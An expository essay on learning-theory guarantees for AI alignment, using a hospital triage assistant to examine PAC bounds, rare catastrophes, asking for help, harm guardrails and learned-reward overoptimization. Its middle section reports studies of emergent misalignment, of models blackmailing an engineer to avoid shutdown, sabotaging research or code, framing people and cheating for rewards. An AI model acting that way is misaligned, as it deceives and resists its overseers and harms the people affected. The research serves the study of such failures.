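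The two calculations are consistent. The first fixes the error per step, while the second fixes the number of stays, so longer stays supply more labels. The second calculation requires that the class contain the doctor's function, that the doctor always follow it, and that the same function apply in every hour. Doctors who get tired do not meet the second of these conditions. If each hour needed its own function, the logarithm of the size of the class would grow with H, and the loss could again grow quadratically.

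### Sampling requirements as well as examples

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026), in *Alignment via Generalization*, propose Aligned-PAC learning, a larger change to the theory. The designer has many requirements instead of one distribution and one measure of error. Each requirement is a triple (ℓ, D, τ), in which ℓ is a loss function that scores the agent's conduct, D is a distribution of situations, and τ is the highest acceptable average loss. A hospital could require that the assistant override at most 1% of endangered patients who refuse treatment. Because D contains only such patients, it no longer matters that they make up 3% of arrivals.

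Their main example is a car that learns to drive by predicting what human drivers do. Many drivers roll slowly through stop signs, although the law requires a full stop, so a model that imitates them well will do the same. A low average loss can also hide dangerous mistakes. On a wide road, drivers vary in where they steer, and a model lowers its loss by predicting this harmless variation accurately. Suppose the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the driver's action, and hazards appear in one scene out of 10,000, where drivers always steer round them. A model that gives a 50% chance to hitting the hazard has a loss of ln 2, or 0.69, in each such scene, which adds only 0.00007 to its average loss. If its average loss on ordinary scenes is 0.001 lower than a safe model's, its overall average is still lower.

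When the requirements are separate, one triple limits the imitation loss in ordinary driving and another limits collisions in hazardous scenes. Once the model meets the first requirement, it gets no further credit for reducing the imitation loss.

Let T be a probability distribution over requirements. The goal is a function h that minimises the chance of violating a requirement drawn from T:

Pr[average loss of h on D > τ], with (ℓ, D, τ) drawn from T.

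The learner now receives n requirements drawn independently from T and can then draw up to m examples in total from their distributions. The theory must therefore establish how many requirements and how many examples are enough. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua also define a more general objective, which reduces to ordinary PAC learning when there is a single requirement and the quantity to minimise is the average loss itself.

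The first results concern whether a finished model's success on the training requirements extends to the rest of T. All losses and thresholds lie between 0 and 1. A requirement that the model meets scores 0, and one that it violates scores the square of the amount by which its loss exceeds the threshold τ. The "mis-alignment gap" is the average score over T minus the average over the training requirements.

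1. Draw N fresh requirements from T, and make N draws with replacement from the training requirements.
2. For each draw, collect k fresh examples, average the model's loss on them, and compute the score.
3. Subtract the average score of the second group from that of the first.

The estimate is within ε of the true gap with probability at least 1 − δ if

N ≥ 8 ln(4/δ)/ε² and k ≥ 1/ε.

By Hoeffding's inequality, N draws keep the sampling error of each average within ε/4. Using only k examples per requirement makes the average score too high by at most 1/(4k), which is another ε/4. Each average is therefore within ε/2 of its true value, so the difference between two averages is within ε of its true value.

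For ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, N is 8 × 4.382/0.01, rounded up to 3,506, and k is 10. The hospital needs 3,506 fresh requirements and 2 × 3,506 × 10 = 70,120 examples, half of them for the training requirements it draws again.

Because the scores are squares, a tolerance of 0.1 allows a model to meet every training requirement, have an estimated gap of 0, and still exceed every other threshold by 0.31. With ε = 0.01, the method needs about 351,000 fresh requirements and 70 million examples. A second method assesses most requirements roughly and only a few closely, so the number of examples grows with 1/ε² instead of 1/ε³. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua prove that no method can improve on this by more than a constant factor, but the constants in their proof are large. At ε = 0.1, the second method needs about 4 million examples. With δ = 0.05, it needs fewer examples than the first only when ε is below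 about 0.0015.

A pass-or-fail test is more practical. The hospital draws fresh requirements, tests the model on examples of each, and accepts it only if its average loss is within the threshold on every requirement. With 60 requirements and 35 examples of each, or 2,100 examples in all, a model that violates more than 10% of requirements by more than 0.1 has at most a 5% chance of passing. As with the test on fresh cases, an acceptable model may still fail by bad luck.

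### Training a model to meet the requirements

Minimising the average loss over all requirements would let a model offset the loss from ignoring refusals by doing better on other requirements. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua propose a method called proxy-boosting instead.

1. Give all n training requirements the same weight.
2. Train a model to minimise the weighted average loss.
3. Test the model on fresh examples from each requirement. Multiply the requirement's weight by e raised to the power η(loss − τ), where η is a small positive number, and rescale the weights so that they add up to 1. Requirements that the model violates gain weight relative to those it meets comfortably.
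4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for B rounds and keep all B models. In use, pick one of them at random for each episode.

The guarantee assumes that some function in the class meets almost every requirement in T with at least γ to spare, and that each training run comes within ξ of the lowest possible weighted loss, where ξ is less than γ. If B ≥ 32 ln((n + 1)/δ)/ρ², where ρ = γ − ξ, then the random mixture of models meets every training requirement with probability at least 1 − δ.

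For 100 requirements with ρ = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, this gives 24,355 rounds, and each round trains a model. Fewer may be enough in practice, but the theorem does not prove it. The guarantee also covers only the average over the mixture, so one model could override the refusal of every patient who happened to get it, as long as the other models respected enough refusals. If two requirements conflict so that no function can meet both, the first assumption is false.

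The proxy-boosting theorem covers only the training requirements. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua leave open, in general, how many training requirements a learner needs to also meet requirements it has not seen. They say that simple cases are tractable. For example, the agnostic bound gives 4,790 training requirements at ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05 for a class of 10⁴⁰ functions whose average losses are known exactly. They have no useful figure for large neural networks. They also leave open how to carry out training runs as good as the theorem assumes.

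The most important open problem for ethics is how to construct T. A requirement that nobody thought of has probability zero, and many near-copies of one requirement give it too much weight. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua suggest having an AI agent propose requirements, but they warn that it may overlook the same things as the model it is meant to check. Aligned-PAC therefore still relies on independent sampling from a fixed distribution, now over requirements. This is an improvement for known dangers, because a hospital no longer needs to predict how often patients will refuse treatment, although it still has to realise that some will.

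### How trained conduct carries over to new situations

No theorem establishes how a large network will act outside its training distribution, so researchers have studied this by experiment. Betley and colleagues (2025) took trained language models and fine-tuned them on answers containing code with security flaws. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) recounts that the models then behaved in toxic and harmful ways on general questions unrelated to code. This effect, known as emergent misalignment, was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct. It did not appear when the code was secure or when the flawed code was presented as educational.

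The educational version is the more informative control. Models trained on it also learned to write flawed code, but their behavior outside coding did not get worse. A model can have low error on coding tasks whether or not its behavior elsewhere gets worse, so a PAC bound for coding tasks could not have distinguished the two outcomes.

In earlier tests, Anthropic placed models in fictional dilemmas where they could reach a goal by unethical means, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) compared ways of training Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 to behave better. They measured how often the model took the unethical option, averaged over scenarios about blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime. Training text is counted in tokens, which are words or parts of words.

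| Added training data | Tokens | Unethical choices |
|---|---|---|
| none | – | 22% |
| refusals to misbehave in similar dilemmas | 30 million | 15% |
| refusals that also reason about ethics | 30 million | about 3% |
| a larger set of the same | 85 million | about 1% |
| advice to users who face dilemmas of their own | 3 million | about 1% |

The last row is surprising because its training cases look least like the test. In the advice data, a person faces the dilemma and the model only talks to them, whereas in the test the model can act. The model trained on advice also did better than the others on a broader automated assessment of its conduct. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained on dilemmas resembling the test, had a blackmail rate near zero but misbehaved in very different situations much more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5. Training cases that closely match a test can therefore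 make the test less informative about how the model behaves in other situations.

Kutasov and colleagues think the advice works because it teaches reasons as well as actions. Consistent with this, the rate of unethical choices rose to 19% when they left out the step in which a model rewrote each piece of advice to fit Anthropic's constitution, which describes the character Anthropic wants Claude to have. But the rewriting could have improved the advice in several ways, and they acknowledge that they cannot fully explain why some of their methods work and that a rate of 0% on their tests does not rule out harmful conduct in other scenarios. Soon afterwards, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, described four more kinds of failure in frontier models acting as autonomous agents: sabotaging code, assisting fraud, coaching whistleblowers and mislabelling.

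A model's earlier training also affects how it generalises from moral training cases. Before fine-tuning, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, trained models on documents discussing a specification of how they should behave. This training acted as an inductive bias, so two models that then received identical fine-tuning could learn different values, depending on which specification their documents had discussed.

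It is less clear how far one can rely on such reading. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reported that training on documents that show AI systems behaving well improved models' later behaviour, and that most of the benefit came from adding these documents in the last tenth of a base model's training, known as midtraining. In March 2026, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* tested the idea on a model about the size of o4-mini. One copy was trained on 230,000 documents in which AI systems choose well, another on 230,000 in which they choose badly, and a third on neither. All three then had the same training in reasoning, mathematics and coding, with no safety training.

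On multiple-choice questions similar to the documents, the three copies ranked as expected, though the differences were smaller than in the original study. In open conversation, the copy trained on documents about good conduct and the copy trained on documents about bad conduct mostly scored about the same, and both did at least as well as the copy trained on neither. On agent tasks, the average scores of the three did not differ significantly. On one benchmark, about concern for people's long-term welfare, the copy trained on bad conduct did better than the one trained on good conduct. OpenAI suggests that the documents may mainly have made AI alignment more prominent to the model, whether they described good or bad conduct.

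Anthropic had better results with documents. Kutasov and colleagues combined documents about Claude's constitution with fictional stories about well-behaved AI systems, and the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. The two companies used different models, documents and later training, so their results do not directly conflict. But they do show that a method that works for one model and set of documents may not work for others.

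Three months later, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI reported a more encouraging result from reinforcement learning in *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*. They rewarded a model for traits such as honesty, openness to correction and concern for human welfare in realistic conversations, which were a small part of its training. A comparison model had the same amount of training without these conversations. The first model did better on 44 of 53 other evaluations, including tests of deception and of cheating to obtain rewards. When the researchers used only conversations about health, behaviour improved outside health as well, and when they left out health and science, answers about health still improved. Good conduct can therefore spread from a narrow set of cases, as bad conduct did in Betley and colleagues' experiments. However, nine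 evaluations showed no gain, and the researchers had to run all 53 to identify them.

In *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) tried to forecast such effects before training. They took 66 values from Anthropic's constitution and trained four open models on 49 of them, one value at a time, using two methods. They then tested the resulting models on a total of 11,188 scenarios, each of which forced a choice between two values. For every pair of values, they calculated how far training on the first had moved the model towards the second. A model that favoured honesty in 60% of the relevant scenarios before training on fairness, and in 80% afterwards, would score 0.5 because it had closed half of the gap to 100%. A fall from 60% to 30%, halfway to zero, would score −0.5.

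The results form a 49-by-66 table. Liu and colleagues checked whether pairs of values that were measured as similar beforehand also had high scores. The rank correlation with the scores was only 0.05 when they measured similarity by the wording of the values' descriptions, but 0.45 when they used the model's internal activity while it applied each value to examples. The maximum for any measure that treats both directions of a pair alike is about 0.89. They also trained models on 64 different sets of six values. Models whose values were more similar by the internal measure kept to them better when text contradicting those values was inserted into the conversation (a correlation of 0.43).

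So a committee that guesses from a list of values how they will affect one another does little better than chance, at least for these models. The internal measure is much more useful, but its correlation of 0.45 accounts for only about a fifth of the variation in the ranks. Liu and colleagues' measure could help a developer decide which side effects of training to test for first. It can't replace λ in a bound on error, because it predicts only the relative sizes of the effects and sets no upper limit on any of them.

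## Is a small average error good enough?

An assistant that learned from representative, correctly labeled cases can meet its guarantee and still do something terrible. Suppose one of the thirty features the hospital records is a deadly, highly contagious infection, which one patient in a million carries, and the assistant sends every such patient to a crowded waiting room. These mistakes add only 0.000001 to its error. With a tolerance of ε = 0.001, it could also be wrong about another 999 patients in every million and still meet the guarantee.

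A department with 200 patients a day would see an infected patient about once in 14 years, but a thousand such departments with copies of the assistant would see one every five days between them. The training cases would probably not expose the fault. If triage depends on at most three of the thirty features, about 20,100 cases are enough for ε = 0.001 and δ = 0.05. A random sample of that size has a 2% chance of including anyone with the infection.

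In *Learning with Catastrophes* (2016), the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano defines a catastrophe as an event so bad that people will not accept it even once. An average error can't reflect this, because it counts an outbreak and a sprained ankle treated out of turn as one mistake each.

### Weighting mistakes by their cost

The obvious remedy is to penalize worse mistakes more heavily. Suppose the penalty is 1 for an ordinary mistake and 1,000,000 for a catastrophic one, and the average penalty must be at most 0.001. An assistant that is wrong about every infected patient then has an average penalty of at least 0.000001 × 1,000,000 = 1, a thousand times the limit.

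This remedy needs far more training cases. The finite-class bound doesn't distinguish between kinds of mistake, so the designer has to allow for every mistake being catastrophic. The error must then be at most 0.001/1,000,000, or one in a billion, which raises the number of cases from 20,100 to 20.1 billion. Counting infected patients gives the same figure. To be wrong about at most one infected patient in a thousand, the assistant must learn from about 20,100 infected patients, and a hospital would have to sample 20.1 billion people to find them.

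If no function in the class fits every label, the number of cases in the agnostic bound grows with the square of the largest loss, from about 10 million to about 10¹⁹. *Online Learning 2: Bandit Learning with Catastrophes*, a forum post about an idea of Jessica Taylor's, finds the same quadratic growth for a learner that tries out candidate policies in a simulation. It proposes using a guess about where the catastrophes lie to draw extra cases.

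Suppose the hospital arranges for one training case in ten to be an infected patient. Such patients are 100,000 times as common in training as in use, so each mistake about them should count 1/100,000 as much, which reduces its loss from 1,000,000 to 10. An assistant that is wrong about all of them still has an average loss of 0.1 × 10 = 1. But the largest single loss is now 10, so the agnostic bound requires about a billion cases instead of 10¹⁹. If the correct function is in the class, about 201,000 are enough.

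This technique, called importance sampling, works even with a rough guess, as long as the guess doesn't give any catastrophic case far too little probability. The post requires this for every policy the learner might choose, and acknowledges that its conditions are hard to meet. The learner's failures during training must also be harmless, for example because they happen in a simulation. Someone must also anticipate the danger, as with Aligned-PAC's separate thresholds.

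Christiano proposes searching for dangers automatically. In his model, a reviewer can judge whether any episode, real or invented, is catastrophic. Before each real episode, a program runs the agent in every possible environment and adds any catastrophe it finds to the training data. A competent learner eventually stops causing catastrophes, but the number of environments grows exponentially with episode length. Christiano therefore suggests replacing the full search with an adversary, a second agent trained to find situations in which the first one fails. This is feasible, but a weak adversary may find no failures even when the agent has some.

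The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* explores ways to estimate the probability of a catastrophe without finding an example, since even billions of samples may contain none. Suppose a network acts catastrophically only when twenty internal features are active together, and each is active 1% of the time. If the features are independent, the probability of catastrophe is 0.01²⁰, or 10⁻⁴⁰. If one common cause activates all twenty, the probability is 1%, so the estimate depends heavily on the assumption of independence. In the experiments the Center reports, its new estimators had not yet done better than importance sampling.

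### Limiting the number of mistakes

Online learning drops the assumption that cases come from a fixed distribution. Patients arrive one at a time, in any order, and an adversary may even choose who comes next. After each decision, the assistant learns which action was correct. The halving algorithm works as follows.

1. Keep a list of all functions in H that have been right about every patient so far.
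2. For the next patient, take the action that most functions on the list recommend.
3. Once the correct action is known, delete every function that recommended a different one.

When the assistant makes a mistake, the correct action had no more votes than the action it took, so at most half of the functions stay on the list. If H contains the target function, that function always stays on the list, so after M mistakes the list has at least one member and at most |H|/2ᴹ. M is therefore at most log₂|H|. For the epidemic agent's class of 10⁴⁰ functions, log₂|H| is 132.9, so the agent makes at most 132 mistakes, however long it runs.

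For infinite classes, the Littlestone dimension replaces log₂|H|. It is the number of mistakes that the worst possible sequence of cases can force on the best learner, and it can be infinite even for very simple classes. Suppose the correct rule is to treat patients immediately if their urgency score exceeds some threshold. An adversary who knows how the assistant decides can always send a patient whose score lies halfway between the highest score known to mean "wait" and the lowest known to mean "treat now". Whichever action the assistant takes, some threshold makes the other one correct. But this class is easy to learn from random samples, because its VC dimension is only 1.

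The bound of 132 mistakes is impressive, but the designer can't control when the mistakes happen. *Statistical learning theory and robust concept learning* points out that one may fall on a pivotal decision. This is likely with rare catastrophes, because functions that agree about every ordinary patient can still disagree about the first infected one. Weighting mistakes by severity doesn't solve the problem because, as *Online Learning 3: Adversarial Bandit Learning with Catastrophes* notes, the loss that standard methods allow often grows in proportion to the gap between the best and worst possible outcomes.

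The bound also requires feedback for as long as the agent acts. In *Handling adversarial errors*, Christiano considers a system that gets feedback on a random 1% of its decisions. It makes about a hundred bad decisions for every one that somebody corrects, so a limit of 132 corrected mistakes allows about 13,200 bad decisions on average. If the hospital freezes the system after a month, there is no limit on bad decisions, because the system can repeat the same mistake forever.

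### Choosing which cases to ask about

With active learning, an assistant could in principle find the correct function before it treats anyone. But a rare catastrophe can be a single unknown exception to a general rule, which active learning can't find efficiently. If every question eliminated half of the candidates, 31 questions would be enough, but asking about one context at a time could take more than a billion.

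The essay on robust concept learning suggests that the learner might prefer the general rule because it has the shortest description, but leaves open whether this would work. Here, that preference would fail whenever the rule had a real exception.

Broader questions would help. If a doctor could say whether a given half of the contexts contains an exception, the assistant could find it in 31 questions. The doctor would have to know this about half a billion contexts without considering each one. This is sometimes possible. For example, a doctor who understands contagion knows that infected patients don't belong in a waiting room, whatever their other features. In such cases, the assistant can find the exception quickly mostly because the doctor understands why it exists.

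### Asking for help instead of acting

An assistant can also keep every function that fits the cases so far, act only when they all agree, and otherwise ask a doctor. If the class contains the target function, this assistant never makes a mistake. But each question may eliminate only one function, so the assistant may need up to |H| − 1 questions. For the class of 26.6 million triage functions, that is about 26.6 million questions, whereas the halving algorithm makes at most 24 mistakes.

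*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) relaxes the demand that all candidates agree. Its imitator starts with a list of possible models of a demonstrator, such as a doctor, and gives each one a prior probability. It updates these probabilities whenever the doctor acts, then shortlists every model whose probability is at least α times the combined probability of that model and all the models ranked above it. The imitator takes each action with the lowest probability that any shortlisted model gives that action, and asks the doctor with the remaining probability.

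| Action | Model 1 | Model 2 | Imitator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat now | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Wait | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Call a senior doctor | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Ask the doctor | – | – | 0.2 |

As long as the true model is on the shortlist, the imitator never does anything on its own that the doctor would never do. Cohen and colleagues assume that the true model is on the original list, with prior probability w greater than α. They assume nothing about how patients arrive and don't require the environment to ever restart. They then prove three results.

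- The true model always stays on the shortlist with probability at least 1 − α/w.
- If one cubes the probability of asking at each step and adds up the results over all time, the expected total is at most |A|(24/w + 12)/α³, where |A| is the number of actions. The imitator therefore asks less and less often, though it may never stop completely.
- If an event is extremely unlikely when the doctor acts, it is also unlikely when the imitator acts and the true model stays on the shortlist. This requires that an action have the same effects whoever chose it.

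The third result would protect infected patients if its bound were tighter. Suppose there are three actions, the true model starts with a probability of 1/2, and α is 0.025. Over 100 decisions, the bound is below 1 only for events that the doctor would cause with a probability below about 10⁻²¹⁰⁰. Cohen and colleagues call the way their bounds depend on w a weakness, and don't know whether better bounds are possible.

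Their simulation was more encouraging. A travel agent recommended restaurants to three clients, who would quit if the recommendations clearly stopped matching their tastes. The imitator began with about half a million possible models of the agent. Over 32,768 steps, it asked for help an average of 487 times, on roughly 4% of the clients' requests. No client quit in any of the 20 runs.

In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) measure an agent's chance of avoiding catastrophe on all T decisions, which is the product of its chances on each decision. The agent can ask a mentor for help, and its regret is the mentor's chance of avoiding catastrophe minus its own. The goal is for both the regret and the share of decisions on which the agent asks for help to approach zero as T grows. Plaut and colleagues assume throughout that when the agent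 copies what the mentor did for a similar input, instead of doing what the mentor would do now, the loss in safety is at most proportional to the distance between the inputs.

Their first theorem shows that, even with this assumption, any agent that asks on a vanishing share of decisions has regret approaching 1 in the worst case, so it almost certainly causes a catastrophe that the mentor would have avoided. The proof divides the possible inputs into many sections, and the correct action in one section gives no information about the others. Suppose there are 10,000 sections and a million decisions, and a wrong action has a 1 in 40,000 chance of causing catastrophe on average and never more than 1 in 20,000. An agent that asks only 100 times has to guess in at least 99% of the sections and guesses wrong in about half of them. Each decision carries little risk, but the agent's chance of avoiding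 catastrophe over all million decisions is about four in a million.

To get a positive result, Plaut and colleagues also assume that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class with finite Littlestone dimension. Finite VC dimension suffices if the inputs are random enough.

The agent occasionally asks the mentor at random and gives more weight to policies that match the answers, which limits how often it makes mistakes. It also asks whenever it is considering an action that it has not seen the mentor take on a nearby input, which limits how dangerous a mistake can be. If n numbers describe each input, the bound on regret shrinks roughly as T^(−1/(2n+1)), and the bound on the share of decisions on which the agent asks shrinks roughly as T^(−1/(4n+2)).

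These rates are slow unless n is small. If two numbers describe each disease in an epidemic, halving the share of decisions on which the agent asks a question takes about a thousand times as many decisions. With thirty numbers, it takes about 5 × 10³⁶ times as many. If the thirty features are all yes-or-no, the agent treats any two different contexts as far apart, so it asks about every patient whose exact combination of features is new.

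Neither theorem rules out catastrophes that the mentor would also cause. If the doctors would also send an infected patient to the waiting room, an agent that did the same would have no regret. Both theorems also assume that a doctor always answers in time. The assumption about similar inputs is doubtful in ethics, where one small difference, such as a refusal, can make a permissible action seriously wrong. But since doctors often know when they face something unfamiliar, asking them is still more promising for rare cases than collecting a larger random sample.

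### Bounding the probability of harm

A mentor may not know what an action will cause. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) proposes a guardrail that estimates the probability of harm before each action and blocks the action if the estimate is too high. The guardrail bases its estimate on the most pessimistic of several theories of how the world works, as long as that theory is still plausible.

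Suppose three theories about a new drug start with equal probability. After some observations, theory A has a probability of 80% and predicts no harm, theory B has 15% and predicts a 1% chance of harm, and theory C has 5% and predicts a 50% chance. The weighted average chance of harm is 2.65%. The guardrail shortlists theories by the same rule as the imitator and uses the highest prediction among them instead of the average. For 95% confidence, α must be less than 0.05 times the prior probability of the true theory. That prior is 1/3, so α must be less than about 0.017. Theory C's 5% is enough to put it on the shortlist, so the bound is 50% and the guardrail blocks the drug.

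With probability at least 1 − δ, the bound holds for every action at every time, even if the observations are not independent. A simpler version uses the theory with the highest product of probability and predicted harm, but it requires independent observations and holds only after an unknown number of them. Both versions require the true theory to have a prior probability above zero.

The weakness of this method is that it is too cautious. If theory A is true, it withholds a harmless drug from the patient. Bengio and colleagues tested their guardrails on a game in which an agent chose among ten options and the game ended in an explosion if the reward was too high. With a very small α, the guardrails blocked almost every action, so there were few explosions and little reward. With α close to 1, they blocked few actions and explosions were frequent.

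The game also shows that limiting the risk of each action doesn't keep the total risk low. Even when a guardrail used the true probabilities, allowing any action with a risk of up to 10% led to many explosions. If all 25 actions in a game carried a 10% risk, the chance of an explosion would be 1 − 0.9²⁵, or about 93%.

Two theories may also differ only in whether "harm" means that harm occurred or that somebody recorded it. As long as the records are accurate, no observation can distinguish these theories. With a small enough α, the guardrail keeps both on the shortlist, so if the first theory counts falsifying the records as harm, the guardrail can block an action that would do so. Bengio and colleagues leave open how to compute the bound for realistic theories and how to stop an agent from learning to exploit errors in the estimate.

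### Low error in a learned reward

An agent that searches for high scores can turn a small average error into a large loss. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri et al., 2024) shows that a reward function learned with low error can still produce a bad policy. Suppose a hospital learns to score treatment plans from 0 to 1. The best plan has a true score of 0.9, and the learned function scores it correctly. A harmful plan has a true score of 0, but the learned function gives it 1. All other scores are correct and below 0.9. An agent that picks the plan with the highest learned score will choose the harmful one.

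If doctors chose the harmful plan for one patient in a thousand, the average error on their records is 0.001 × 1 = 0.001. But an agent that maximises the learned score chooses the harmful plan for every patient, so its average true score is 0 instead of 0.9.

The agent causes this distribution shift itself by making a rare choice a thousand times as common. An average error below 0.0009 would have prevented it, because the learned scores could not then be wrong by enough to rank the harmful plan above the best one. The error a designer can tolerate therefore depends on how often the worst plans appear in the data. If no doctor ever tried the harmful plan, the learned function could have zero error on the records and still rank that plan first.

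### Low stakes and high stakes

Christiano's *Low-stakes alignment* describes the settings in which average performance is enough. A situation is low-stakes if no small number of decisions matters much, so that people can keep collecting data and retraining the system before anything irreversible happens. When new kinds of cases appear, the system may act badly for a while, but it does little harm in total while it adjusts.

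Let ρ be the largest difference that one decision can make, k the number of decisions that pass before the system can learn from new data, and T the total number of decisions. The goal is to keep the total loss, relative to an agent that always decides well, on the order of ρk√T. Since √T grows more slowly than T, the loss per decision shrinks over time. Standard theory provides such a bound for some simple models. For neural networks, Christiano gives only an informal argument that a similar bound should hold.

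Suppose an assistant sees 73,000 patients in a year and learns immediately from each one, so k = 1. The square root of 73,000 is about 270. If the worst mistake makes a patient wait an extra ten minutes, the formula gives 2,700 minutes of extra waiting in total, or about two seconds per patient, ignoring constant factors. The same formula gives 270 deaths if the worst mistake kills a patient.

An average guarantee can be good enough for deciding which of two sprained ankles to treat first. With infected patients, the hospital needs to prevent even the first mistake, for example with a rule that always isolates them. Many medical decisions lie between these extremes. Plaut and colleagues count any irreparable harm as a catastrophe, including serious medical errors, but hospitals accept that some such errors will happen. Christiano warns that low stakes don't make a system safe. If people can't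 understand what it is doing, things may get worse through thousands of small changes, none of which seems important enough to stop.

Society tolerates some mistakes from people, but it doesn't apply the same limit to all of them. A doctor may keep practising after misjudging 3% of patients, but not after deliberately killing one. Cohen and colleagues observe that people tolerate events with a one-in-ten chance but keep the chance of most truly devastating ones below 1%. If a defender of average guarantees appeals to society's tolerance of human mistakes, the comparison therefore supports a stricter limit for worse mistakes.

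Hospitals can't confirm such tolerances by testing either doctors or machines, because checking a limit of one in a million takes about three million test cases. A hospital trusts a new doctor without this evidence partly because it knows a lot about what medically trained people understand and would refuse to do. An assistant that agreed with the hospital's doctors about 20,100 ordinary patients might have none of that understanding, so the hospital has less reason to trust it with a patient unlike those patients.
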